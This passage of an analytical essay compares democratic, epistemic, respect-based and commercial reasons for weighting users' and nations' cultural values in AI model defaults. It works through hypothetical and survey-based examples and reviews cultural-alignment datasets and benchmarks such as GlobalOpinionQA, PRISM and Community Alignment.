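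Gârbacea's remedy is bounded personalisation. The system may freely adapt its tone, format and level of detail, but may adapt on value-laden topics only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety and the treatment of third parties stay the same for everyone. The eldest child's question is value-laden and affects third parties, so the assistant could adapt its emphasis to the child but should not hide what the parents stand to lose. A purely commercial design would include that limit only if breaking it drove customers away or led to fines.

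Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that, under certain conditions, competition can force selfish companies to serve each user well. In their model, each company commits to a way of conversing, and then each user picks the company whose advice helps them most. The companies have their own aims. For example, a drug maker might offer doctors a diagnostic assistant that favours its own drugs. The main condition is that each company's interests split into separate parts for separate users, and that some mixture of the companies' interests in a user comes close to that user's own, so no single company has to be trustworthy. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, studied the case of one user.

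If companies can personalise, every user ends up nearly as well off as with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the companies know. Otherwise, some company could gain by offering a badly served user something better without changing what its other users get. If each company must treat all its users alike, the same condition still allows a stable outcome in which users learn nothing useful.

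One of their examples, with a single company, shows how a shared policy can hurt people. Two users face the same choice between two options, each equally likely to be right. A user gets 1 for choosing correctly, 0 for choosing wrongly and 2/3 for waiting, so without advice both wait. The company, which knows the answer, gets 1/4 if the first user chooses correctly, 1/6 if the first user waits, and 1/2 if the second user waits. It gets 1/4 in total if it tells both users and 2/3 if it tells neither. It therefore tells neither, and the first user loses out because the company wants the second to wait. With personalisation, it could tell only the first user and get 3/4. The second user would still need a competitor to get advice.

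Collina and colleagues tested their conditions on survey answers from American demographic groups, using language models to stand in for the companies. Mixtures of models matched each group's opinions better than the best single model, and adding models improved the match, though very conservative respondents remained the hardest political group to match. Errors were 30–40% larger for the stricter condition that protects users under a shared policy. The models were not actually competing, and the test measured average errors, whereas the theorems depend on worst-case errors. The theory also assumes that users can tell which assistant serves them best and are free to choose it, which captive users are not.

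### When the payer is someone else

If an employer pays for the assistant, the employer is the customer. Suppose the firm offering the job abroad also provides the assistant that the eldest child consults. The firm wants the child to accept, so a supplier that wants to keep the contract has a reason to make the assistant favour accepting by default. The child's own values count only if unhappy staff would make the firm cancel. A contract for 10,000 employees can depend on one purchasing manager, and the supplier then has to consider how ready that manager is to cancel.

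In an assistant funded by advertising, the revenue term r(i) is what advertisers will pay for user i's attention, which varies with the advertiser. Veiga and Weyl note in *Multidimensional Heterogeneity and Platform Design* that a seller of luxury goods may care a lot about the wealth of a publication's readers, and a seller of basic necessities much less. They also recall that radio stations introduced soap operas because housewives controlled family purchases and advertisers would pay to reach them. Two users who pay nothing and like the assistant equally can therefore have very different weights.

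A government that can close a market affects every customer in it at once. If the market brings in $50 million a year, and a change to the defaults would cut the risk of closure by ten percentage points, the change is worth $5 million a year, over 50 times the value of a one-point gain in satisfaction across the whole captive group. The government has this influence whether or not its citizens agree with it. Local defaults make it easier for the company to give in, because it can satisfy one government without changing the answers people elsewhere receive.

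Non-users have no weight of their own. The ageing parents count if they might subscribe, or if their child would cancel after seeing how the advice had affected them. In the second case they count only because of the child's reaction, so they don't count if the child is happy abroad.

### Is buying a kind of voting?

The economist Ludwig von Mises would have said that this design does take account of the public. In *Human Action* (1949) he compared consumers to a captain whose orders businesses must obey or go bankrupt. He thought the market did better than an election, in which only the majority's votes take effect. Publishers print poetry as well as detective stories, and bakers make bread for people on special diets, so on the market "no vote is cast in vain". This addresses a real weakness of majority rule, because a 40% minority that lost all twenty votes on an assistant's defaults could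 instead buy an assistant with the defaults it wanted.

Fixed costs limit the argument. Marginal Revolution is hopeful about markets but accepts that nobody will stage Samuel Beckett in Topeka, Kansas, for five viewers. Their spending would not cover the cost of the production, much as the spending of a group of 100,000 would not cover the cost of a separate default in the earlier example. Spending also has little influence if it would continue whatever the company did. In the earlier example of captive users, they provide 90% of the revenue but have 23% of the weight.

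Purchasing power is also unequal. Mises concedes that the rich cast more votes, but replies that earlier votes made them rich, since people in a pure market economy get rich by serving consumers well. This hardly explains why a Dutch user can spend more than an equally hard-working user in a much poorer country. Even if someone fairly earned their wealth by selling good furniture, that seems a strange reason to give them more influence over what assistants tell other families. In an extract reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market*, the legal philosopher Bruno Leoni likens the case for equal votes to saying that everyone must get a dollar bill so that all have the same purchasing power. Someone with democratic reasons for representative AI could accept the comparison and argue that everyone should have the same purchasing power. Equal voting budgets come close to this,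 but actual markets don't start with equal budgets.

The philosopher Debra Satz argues that a market in votes would raise ethical concerns even if all the traders had equal market power, were well informed and ended up better off in their own judgment. If votes are supposed to give people equal control, a person who sells their vote gives up that control, even at a good price.

It also wouldn't help the parents, because the assistant's price doesn't reflect the harm to them. Satz notes that economists often deal with such harms, such as pollution, by creating further markets that put a price on them. Such a market is hard to imagine here, because the parents would need a right to charge for advice given to their adult child.

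Mises allows one exception to the rule of consumers, monopoly pricing, but a company without serious rivals can also neglect its customers' values. Satz notes that natural monopolies might justify forms of public ownership, though public ownership would bring back the question of who controls the owner. Comparing buying to voting works best for choices such as how formal an assistant sounds, where variety is easy to offer and the user bears the consequences.

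### How one company makes the case

Companies rarely publish a profit formula for cultural alignment. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) is a statement from a firm that sells language models to businesses. It draws on an online survey of 81 volunteers from over 22 countries, half of whom work in technology or engineering. Its main passages appeal to different reasons:

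| Passage, mostly in paraphrase | Appeal |
| --- | --- |
| People who are not proficient in English get less use out of AI | Service |
| Better AI would suit its formality and guidance to the user's culture | Service |
| 63% of respondents said that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once | Respect |
| Many respondents fear that AI will marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes | Respect |
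| AI needs cultural awareness to "respect and serve the needs of users globally" | Both |
| Productivity gains will go mostly to people who are already privileged | Fair distribution |
| Badly served users leave, so less data from their communities reaches developers | Service, and possibly commercial |

The wording emphasises service even where it mentions respect. According to the statement, technology should respect the *needs of users*, which is close to saying that it should meet them. Taylor and Kymlicka were concerned with the standing of cultures and their members, including people who will never use the product. Cohere comes closer to this when it worries that people might adapt to AI advice rooted in dominant cultures and lose touch with their own heritage. A company could cause this even if its customers were completely satisfied.

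The statement comes closest to a commercial reason in its sentence about users leaving. That sentence describes the first step of the profit formula, in which poor answers make people less likely to stay. But it then describes the harm as a loss of data, which hurts the communities whose models improve more slowly as a result, and does not mention lost sales. A reader could reasonably take it as a polite version of the business case or as a sincere worry about exclusion.

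No part of the statement is democratic. Respondents supply complaints and examples, but nobody proposes giving them control over what the company does with that feedback.

The survey would also be a poor basis for commercial weights. It found that 89.5% of respondents whose primary language was not English had switched from that language when using AI, mainly for better answers. These users were badly served, but those who switch to English may remain paying customers. The published results do not show how much respondents spend or whether they have changed provider, and Cohere did not require them to say which models they were describing.

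## When do the four reasons lead to different answers?

The four designs can produce opposite defaults from the same opinions. In a hypothetical case, a company must decide what its assistant does when a user talks about moving away from ageing parents. Default A is to raise the parents' needs unprompted, and default B is to discuss them only if the user does. The assistant serves three nations, where everyone supports either A or B. Within each nation, users and non-users support A at the same rate.

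| Nation | Population | Share of users | Support for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 600 million | 20% | 70% |
| Q | 300 million | 30% | 40% |
| R | 100 million | 50% | 20% |

If each person has one vote, A wins with 56% (0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 20). If each nation has one vote and follows its own majority, B wins by two to one. If votes are weighted by user share, A gets 36%, so a company that wants to please its customers also chooses B.

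When a design averages opinions, the result depends on how far each nation is from an even split. For weights w(g) and percentages of support s(g), A wins if

Σ w(g) · (s(g) − 50) > 0

Support for A is 20 points above half in P, 10 points below half in Q and 30 points below half in R. With population weights, P contributes 12 points towards A (0.6 × 20), while Q and R together contribute 6 points against it. With user weights, P contributes only 4 points towards A, while Q and R together contribute 18 against it.

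Sending delegates complicates the democratic result. If nations vote as blocks weighted by population, P has 600 of the 1,000 votes, so A wins whatever people in Q and R think. If the weights are the square roots of the populations, P has 24.5 votes, Q has 17.3 and R has 10. Any two nations can then outvote the third, and B wins by 27.3 to 24.5. Square-root weights are fair only if people's opinions are independent, which is hard to believe when support ranges from 20% to 70% across the nations. Someone who wants equal control can avoid the problem by pooling individual votes.

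### Accuracy and parity come apart

For the epistemic design, suppose the company samples 600 people from P, 300 from Q and 100 from R, and that errors correlate at 0.05 within each nation and not at all between nations. The samples are then equivalent to about 19.4, 18.8 and 16.8 independent judgments. P's sample is six times as large as R's but counts for only about 15% more, and A gets about 44%. With these samples, any within-nation correlation above about 0.004 would push A below half.

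So far, accuracy and parity both favour B. But suppose a historian finds that Q and R took their moral teachings from the same texts, so that their errors correlate as if they were one nation. Their 400 respondents, 35% of whom support A, then count as a single tradition, equivalent to about 19.1 independent judgments. A's weighted support rises to about 53%, so A wins. Although nobody has changed their mind, a designer who wants accuracy should now switch to A.

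A designer who gives peoples equal votes out of respect should ignore the discovery, because Q and R are still two peoples and B still wins by two to one. The two reasons can therefore support the same weights for years and then support different ones when a historical fact is discovered.

The epistemic result of 53% is also less solid than it looks. It counts Q three times as heavily as R within the merged tradition, because the company interviewed three times as many people in Q. If Q and R counted equally, the tradition's support for A would be 30%, and A would get 50.2% overall, which the designer should treat as a tie.

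Respect-based reasons do not always support B either. If the company draws a panel in proportion to population and guarantees every people at least 1% of the seats, R already has 10%, so the guarantee changes nothing and A keeps its 56%. If each people has a veto instead, P can block B and R can block A, which leaves no default. People who agree that cultures deserve equal respect could therefore disagree about the default until they settle what that respect requires.

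For the worst-off-group rule, we can measure satisfaction as the share of a nation's people who get the default they support. A satisfies only 20% of people in R, while B satisfies at least 30% everywhere, so the rule selects B. If the company can use A in some conversations and B in others, the rule selects an even split, which gives every nation 50%. Using A more often would push R below 50%, and using B more often would push P below it. The rule selects an even split whenever at least one group leans each way, even if 99 groups favour A and one narrowly favours B. This strongly protects a minority, but it means the result barely depends on how many people support each default.

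| Design | Result | What would reverse it, other things equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, one vote | A, with 56% | Support for A in P falls below 60% |
| One nation, one vote | B, by 2 to 1 | Support for A in Q rises above 50% |
| Effective numbers, three traditions | B, with 56% | Q and R turn out to share a tradition |
| User share | B, with 64% | P's share of users rises above 53% |
| Worst-off nation, one default | B | Support for A in P rises above 80% |

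(The figure for user share assumes that Q and R keep their present ratio of users.)

Four of these designs choose B, so an outsider who saw only the default could not tell which of them the company had used. The outsider could learn more from seeing what makes the company change the default. If it switched to A after signing up millions of users in P, that would suggest it was trying to suit its customers. If it switched after the historian's discovery, that would suggest it was trying to be accurate.

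### One default or several

All these results assume that the three nations must share a default. With B everywhere, 64% of users get what they want. If P gets A while Q and R keep B, the figure rises to 72%. The company would make this change only if the extra revenue covered the cost of a separate default.

Local defaults also do better when people count equally, satisfying 68% of people across the three populations, compared with 56% when A is the shared default. Local defaults suit equality between peoples too, since each nation decides for itself. Democratic, respect-based and commercial designers could therefore all accept local defaults, even though they disagree about a shared one.

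The epistemic designer has a harder decision. If it is right to raise the parents' needs, it is presumably right in Q as well, and a default that follows local opinion there would be popular but still mistaken. The right advice can still vary with circumstances. If P has no state pensions and R has generous ones, an assistant may have good reason to mention the parents in P but not in R. A difference in opinion alone does not justify different defaults, unless each society's own standard determines which advice is correct there.

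### Five real countries

Real survey figures are a better test here than an invented case, which could be chosen to make the designs disagree. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Respondents judged whether each of nine behaviours was morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. Divorce is a suitable example because it affects families and divides the five most populous countries in the survey. The AI's default could be either to treat divorce as morally wrong or not to.

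| Country | Population, 2026 | Share of worldwide Claude use, 2025 | Call divorce morally unacceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1,477 million | 7.2% | 65% |
| United States | 349 million | 21.6% | 23% |
| Indonesia | 288 million | about 1.9% | 45% |
| Nigeria | 242 million | about 0.9% | 55% |
| Brazil | 214 million | 3.7% | 21% |

The populations come from Worldometer, whose figures for the three largest countries match the United Nations projections in *Population Projections by Country to 2100*. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) gives the shares of Claude use for India, the United States and Brazil. The shares for Indonesia and Nigeria are estimates. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, Indonesia's use is 0.36 times what its working-age population would predict, Nigeria's 0.2 times and India's 0.27 times. Scaling India's 7.2% share by these ratios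 and by total population in millions gives Indonesia 7.2 × (0.36 × 288) / (0.27 × 1,477), or about 1.9%. The same method gives Nigeria about 0.9%, which is probably a little high because children make up more of Nigeria's population.

One vote per person again gives a different answer from the other three designs. The assistant would treat divorce as wrong, because 52% of the combined population hold that view. With one vote per nation, the view loses three to two, and weighting by Claude use reduces its share to 33%. It also loses under the worst-off-group rule. If the assistant treated divorce as wrong, the least satisfied group would be Brazilians, at 21%, whereas under the alternative it would be Indians, at about 35%.

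Under square-root weights, India and Nigeria together have 54.0 votes against 50.3 for the other three nations, so the view that divorce is wrong wins. The result differs from the invented case because Nigeria agrees with India, whereas no other nation agreed with the largest one in that case.

If the aim is accuracy, samples of 1,000 people per country with the same correlation of 0.05 would give every country an effective number of 19.6. The five countries would then count equally, and 42% would call divorce wrong. But five countries may not represent five traditions. Most Americans and Brazilians come from Christian backgrounds, and merging the two countries raises the figure to 47%. The result reverses only if traditions are grouped very broadly. If Christianity and Islam count as one tradition because of their common ancestry, the other four countries together get the same weight as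 India, and the figure rises to 50.5%.

That map is hard to defend. Evans and colleagues found that 93% of Muslims in Indonesia call abortion morally wrong, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel. Among European Christians, the figure ranges from 7% in Sweden to 40% in Spain. Such wide differences suggest that people's moral views have important sources besides a shared religion, although correlated verdicts are not the same as correlated errors.

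The democratic majority is also fragile. India has 57% of the five countries' population, and in the winter of 2013–14 only 53% of Indians called divorce wrong. If that were still the figure, the overall share holding that view would be 46%, and all the designs except square-root blocks and population-weighted blocks would reject it. The majority also depends on which countries are included. The five contain only about 31% of the world's population, and the survey did not include China. Adding China would overturn the 52% majority if fewer than about 45% of Chinese people called divorce wrong.

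A survey of people's moral views also doesn't measure how they want an assistant to behave by default. A person can think divorce is wrong and still not want an assistant to say so to a stranger in an unhappy marriage. A company that really wanted to share control would have to ask people how the assistant should behave.

### The other questions

Divorce might be an unusual case, so the same weights are worth applying to every question that Pew asked in all five countries.

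| Behaviour | Call it unacceptable, by population | Countries with a majority calling it unacceptable | Call it unacceptable, by Claude use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Married people having an affair | 81% | 5 of 5 | 86% |
| Gambling | 73% | 4 of 5 | 48% |
| Using marijuana | 73% | 4 of 5 | 44% |
| Having an abortion | 69% | 4 of 5 | 57% |
| Drinking alcohol | 63% | 3 of 5 | 34% |
| Homosexuality | 61% | 3 of 5 | 46% |
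| Getting a divorce | 52% | 2 of 5 | 33% |
| Using contraceptives | 38% | 0 of 5 | 19% |

Weighting the five countries by population and giving each country one vote lead to different answers on only one of the eight questions, divorce. Averaging the countries equally, as the epistemic design does if each is a separate tradition, always gives the same answer as the national votes. Weighting by Claude use gives different answers from weighting by population on five questions. In this sample, weighting by use therefore differs more from both population weighting and national votes than those two differ from each other.

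The table also shows that a developer who puts homosexuality to a worldwide vote would have to accept an assistant that treats gay users as doing something wrong, whether votes are counted by person or by nation. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view of individual rights, this question would not be put to a vote. Someone who thinks that equal control requires a vote on everything cannot offer gay users this protection.

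### Whose users?

Claude's users are not typical of all AI users, and a company hoping to win customers from its rivals would want to know about the whole market. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United States used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 15.4% in the Global South. The report's ranking covers only the 25 countries with the highest rates, so it has no separate figures for India, Indonesia, Nigeria or Brazil.

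India is probably close to that average. Its rate in late 2025 was 15.7%, when the Global South averaged 14.1%, according to an article in the Indian newspaper Vartha Bharati about Microsoft's previous report. Suppose that all four countries are at the current average, that people aged 15 to 64 make up the same fraction of every population, and that each country's AI users divide over divorce as its people do. Then about 49% of AI users in the five countries would call divorce wrong.

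In the second quarter of 2026, the rates rose to 33.0% in the United States and 16.2% in the Global South, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The American rate is still about twice the Global South's, so the result is still 49%.

That is far from the 33% for Claude and too close to half to be conclusive. On the four other questions where Claude's weights gave a different answer from population weights, market-wide weights give the same answer as population weights. A company designing for commercial reasons could therefore get opposite defaults on gambling, marijuana, alcohol and homosexuality, depending on whether it wants to keep Claude's current users or appeal to AI users in general.

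The estimates behind the 49% are rough. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft mainly observes Windows desktops and tablets and scales up its figures to include phones. One visit to an AI tool counts the same as daily use, and some countries get a regional average because they have too little data. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) adds that the data only partly cover Apple devices.

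Another comparison suggests that Microsoft undercounts American AI users by a wide margin. OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India in February 2026, and TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* ranks India behind the United States. ChatGPT alone must therefore have more than 100 million weekly users in the United States, but Microsoft's rate implies that only about 70 million working-age Americans use any AI product. Counting more American users would lower the 49%, although Microsoft may also undercount Indians who use AI on their phones.

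The Claude figures measure use, so a person who holds fifty conversations counts more than one who holds two. India's share was lower in Anthropic's sample of conversations from November 2025, at 5.8%, but using that figure would move the result on divorce only from 33% to 32%. Revenue and readiness to leave would be better weights than either measure, but none of these sources reports them by country.

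The assumption that users think like other people in their country probably matters more. Evans and colleagues found that less educated adults are more likely to object to nearly all the behaviours, and older adults to several. In Mexico, 70% of adults with less than a secondary education call marijuana use wrong, compared with 39% of those with more education. AI users are probably younger and better educated than average, so they probably object less than the national figures imply. A company that surveyed its own users might find even less support for treating divorce as wrong. The democratic design avoids this problem because it also counts people who do not use AI.

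User shares also depend on what companies do. Microsoft says that adoption in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after ChatGPT use surged with the release of GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean. Better Korean probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since other things happened in South Korea at the same time, but a nation may have few users because the assistant serves it badly. In the invented case, if the three nations used the assistant at the same rate, their user shares would equal their population shares and the commercial design would switch to A. A company that sets its defaults by current user share could keep P's share low and then treat that as a reason to ignore P.

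On Microsoft's figures, growth in AI use is not yet bringing commercial weights closer to democratic ones. People in the Global North were 1.75 times as likely as people in the Global South to use AI in early 2025, and 1.79 times as likely a year later. Microsoft emphasises the gap in use, which widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points over the same period, but the ratio matters more for weights.

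### When all the designs agree

If every group has a majority on the same side, the weights make no difference, because any weighted average of figures above 50% is also above 50%. The countries all vote the same way, and the worst-off-group rule chooses the same default even when mixing is allowed. Local defaults are identical, so nobody needs to pay for a second one. In all 25 countries that Pew surveyed, at least half of adults call affairs unacceptable, with France lowest at 53%. In every country, fewer than half object to contraceptives, with India highest at 48%. For each of the other seven behaviours, at least half object in some countries and fewer than half in others.

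Two exceptions remain. A designer with good evidence that a tradition is usually wrong about a question would treat its answer as evidence for the opposite one. A company's customers may also hold different views from the rest of their country, so where the majority is as narrow as it is in France, most customers could favor the other side.

Designs can agree even when groups disagree, if the dissenting groups are close to evenly split. On abortion, Americans have 61% of the weight when countries are weighted by Claude use, but 47% of them call it wrong, only three points below half. Compared with an even split, this lowers the weighted share calling abortion wrong by less than two points, which the other four countries easily outweigh.

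The weights can also be the same when opinions differ. Democratic and commercial averages match if people everywhere use the assistant at the same rate, bring in the same revenue and are equally ready to leave. Democratic averages match parity if the nations have equal populations. Parity matches the epistemic design if each nation is one independent tradition, the traditions are equally reliable, and the samples are large. Even if all these conditions hold, a vote by nations could give a different answer from the averages. If support for A is 90%, 45% and 45% in three equally large nations, 60% of the people support A, but it loses by two nations to one.

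Assistants probably face fewer disagreements in practice than these surveys suggest, because pollsters choose subjects that people dispute. Few pollsters would ask whether an assistant should help a man forge his mother's signature to sell her house, and an assistant built on any of the designs would very likely refuse.

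## Which reason do the samples and benchmarks of cultural alignment fit?

Researchers who study cultural alignment mostly collect people's opinions and score models against them. They rarely set an assistant's defaults, but they decide whom to ask and how to combine the results, and a developer who trains a model to do well on a score adopts those decisions. Five questions about a dataset or a score can narrow down which reason it would serve.

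| Question | Accuracy | Equal say | Equal respect for peoples | Customers | Convenience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do non-users count? | Yes, if they have something to contribute | Yes, if the system affects them | Yes | Only if they might become customers | Only if the available data include them |
| Does a group's size matter? | Hardly | Yes, in proportion | No, under parity | Only the number of customers | No, unless the data come that way |
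| Do correlated groups count for less? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Can a minority block a result? | No | Not on ordinary questions | In some versions | Only by threatening to leave | No |
| Does revenue matter? | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The last column describes a team that has no view about representation and uses whatever data it can get. The World Values Survey comes sorted by country. Such a team will compute one result per country and take the plain average, because that is the least work. This produces parity between countries, so the team's design differs from one based on respect for peoples only if the design based on respect includes a veto.

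Equal weights are therefore weak evidence of respect. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 90% of teams motivated by respect and 80% of teams motivated by convenience would weight countries equally. If the two motives seemed equally likely beforehand, equal weights would move the odds in favor of respect only to 9 to 8. A feature that takes money or effort is more informative. If 40% of the respect-motivated teams and 5% of the convenience-motivated teams would recruit separately in dozens of countries, that feature would move even odds to 8 to 1. A stated purpose is also evidence, but writing one takes little effort.

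The test works badly for respect owed to persons, since that reason prescribes hearings and justifications more than weights.

### Whom the researchers asked

GlobalOpinionQA required no recruitment because it used answers people had already given to surveys. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave to each option with the share of a country's respondents who had chosen it. They then averaged the similarity over the questions to give each country one score.

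The answers from Anthropic's model were closest to public opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Prompting the model to answer as a Russian moved its answers towards Russian opinion overall, but sometimes much too far. For example, it then gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians chose.

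On the five questions, non-users count, because pollsters interview the general public, while population and revenue play no part. This fits equal respect for peoples and convenience equally well. Durmus and colleagues say they chose these surveys because they were based on rigorous social science, included respondents from across the world, and had multiple-choice answers that are easy to score. They hope for systems that "represent and serve all people equitably", but make no definitive claims about ideal levels of cultural representation. They also acknowledge that averaging a country's answers hides disagreement within it. Because each country is scored separately, they did not have to decide how to weight countries against one another.

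Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) chose participants more carefully for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The participants chatted with language models on subjects of their own choosing, including values and controversies, and rated up to four replies to each opening message. About 16% had not knowingly used such a model before, so this sample also included non-users, but only those who spoke English and did paid work online.

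In the United States and Britain, the team matched participants to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, which fits the aim of giving people an equal say within each country. Elsewhere, it ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that brought regions close to parity in their number of participants. The quotas are also decent evidence of a motive beyond convenience, because Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America and an open call would mostly have recruited people from those regions.

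Convenience still affected the makeup of the full sample, because census-matched samples were available only for the United States and Britain, and each needed at least 300 people. The plan therefore gave at least 40% of the places to these two countries, which together have about 5% of the world's population. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the dataset towards countries already over-represented in AI research.

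Kirk and colleagues describe their motive as "participation as justice", and they value participants' specialised knowledge of their own communities. "Justice" suggests respect or equal control as the reason, while valuing specialised knowledge could reflect a concern for accuracy. Equal control is the hardest to support, because participants had no power over what developers did with their ratings. Kirk and colleagues concede this when they say that participation requires being heard as well as being asked.

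One of their experiments shows why the reason matters. They repeatedly drew a sample of participants, picked the model its members rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Small samples were more likely to lead to a poor choice. Samples of 100 white Americans seemed to lead to better choices for the American population as a whole than representative samples of 100 did, but left non-white Americans worse off. A company that cared only about average satisfaction would have a reason to leave non-white people off the panel, while someone who wants people to have an equal say would reject such a panel whatever its results.

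No model satisfied most people. When American participants saw the most popular model's reply beside three others, they picked it at most 45% of the time. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI should reflect their values. Across the whole dataset, they rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides, compared with 86 to 89 for qualities such as factual accuracy. If people are given an equal say, some may vote against representative AI.

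### Meta's two samples

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), Meta's researchers collected opinions in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They surveyed 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited to be nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. The 233,319 comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset come from different people, 3,603 annotators whom the researchers hired through a data-labelling platform. Of these annotators, 2,215 belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

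In the survey, each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the replies so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced. The fourth was the default reply from Llama, Meta's model. The main analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression.

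In every country, people's scores varied widely on both dimensions. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the region that the models covered. GPT-4o classified the models' answers. It agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time on the replies shown to people, so the 41% figure is less certain than the direction in which the models leaned.

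This lean limits what careful recruitment can achieve, because annotators can choose only among replies that models generate. With ordinary sampling, a set of four replies contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average across models. An annotator who wanted the eldest child to hear about duty would often have found no such reply, and no later weighting of the votes could recover the missing preference. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked one model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values, which raised the figure to 60%. They used this method for Community Alignment. PRISM used ordinary sampling, so its varied participants chose from a narrow range of replies.

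Zhang and colleagues' project fits the commercial reason only loosely, although their statement that models should accommodate the values of "a worldwide user base" sounds commercial. The nationally representative samples include people who will never use Meta's products, and Meta released the dataset openly, so its rivals can use it. Meta could still have a commercial motive, since a growing company wants to know about potential customers and releasing data openly can also help a business.

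The choice of countries suggests that accuracy was not the aim. Four of the five have a largely Christian heritage, and France and Italy are neighbours. A designer looking for independent moral traditions would probably have replaced one of them with a country such as China or Egypt. The three projects also asked people what they thought or preferred, and none gave correlated groups less weight.

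### An average over countries is parity

GlobalOpinionQA can avoid weights because it scores each country separately, but a researcher who wants one number per model has to weight the countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models with World Values Survey answers to 144 questions in 66 countries. For each question, it measured how far a model's distribution of answers would have to move to match a country's, and rescaled the result so that 1 meant a perfect match. GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.8621, averaged over questions and then over countries.

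With k countries, such an average is

S = (1/k) · Σ S(c)

where S(c) is the score for country c. Every country has the weight 1/k, which is parity, whether or not anyone defended it. Suppose that one model improves on an earlier version by 0.05 in a country of 1.4 billion people, while another improves by 0.03 in each of two countries of 1 million. The second model gets the higher average, because 0.06 is more than 0.05. With weights proportional to population, the first model's improvement would count for over a thousand times as much. A country that split in two would also double its influence on the ranking, which is a familiar weakness of parity.

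Nothing about this average suggests that Liu and colleagues wanted to treat peoples as equals. They chose the World Values Survey for its standard questions, many translations and repeated waves. They do hypothesise that the ideal goal for a model is the average distribution of human opinion, but that average is undefined until someone chooses the weights. For China and the Netherlands alone, acceptance of the duty to parents was 55% under one choice of weights and about 97% under another.

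A case for equal weights is easier to find in Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They asked whether models can imitate the survey answers of different populations equally well. They divided the respondents of 59 countries into 2,420 groups, such as women aged 18 to 24 in one country, and measured how closely each model reproduced each group's answers. After averaging the groups within each country, they calculated

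inequality = standard deviation of the countries' scores / mean of the countries' scores

Among nine older open models, GLM-4-9B had the highest average accuracy (0.739), but ChatGLM3-6B had the lowest inequality (0.029, compared with 0.049 for GLM-4-9B). Judging from a composite score that combines the two measures, ChatGLM3-6B's accuracy was only about 0.68. The models generally imitated wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately.

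Jian and colleagues defend using the country as a unit because earlier research does so and because survey answers differed more between countries than between sexes, age groups, education levels or income levels. These reasons support separating countries, but they don't show that each country should count equally. The equal weights follow from their aim of comparable accuracy for every population, which they take from research on fairness in machine learning. Weighting countries equally fits equal respect for peoples better than any other score discussed here, since a developer could neglect small nations with little effect on a population-weighted score. It does not fit giving people an equal say, because within a country a group with eleven respondents counts as much as one with hundreds.

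An index of inequality has a defect, because a developer can improve it by making the best-served countries worse off. If a model's accuracy is 0.8 for one country and 0.6 for another, the mean is 0.7 and the inequality is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14. If accuracy for the first country fell to 0.62, the inequality would drop to about 0.016, although neither country would be better served. Jian and colleagues report average accuracy alongside the index because a uniformly poor model could look equal. But their composite, the square root of the product of average error and inequality, would also improve in this example, falling from 0.21 to 0.08 (lower is better). The worst-off-group rule would rate the model the same before and after the change, because accuracy for the second country stays at 0.6.

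Scoring by country is common but not universal. Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 papers, some of them more than once, for a total of 38 uses.

| Aim for the model | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show the range of views | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt a requested view | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Match how common each view is | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 |

The counts cover only papers that met strict criteria, not the whole field. A "whole population" can be a sample from one nation, so the 7 uses in that column do not necessarily concern all of humanity. The zeros in the top row are more interesting for equal respect. Someone who wants a system to describe a tradition and its internal disagreements would need to test whether a model covers the range of views within a people, and Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible paper that did so.

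### Equal weights without equality

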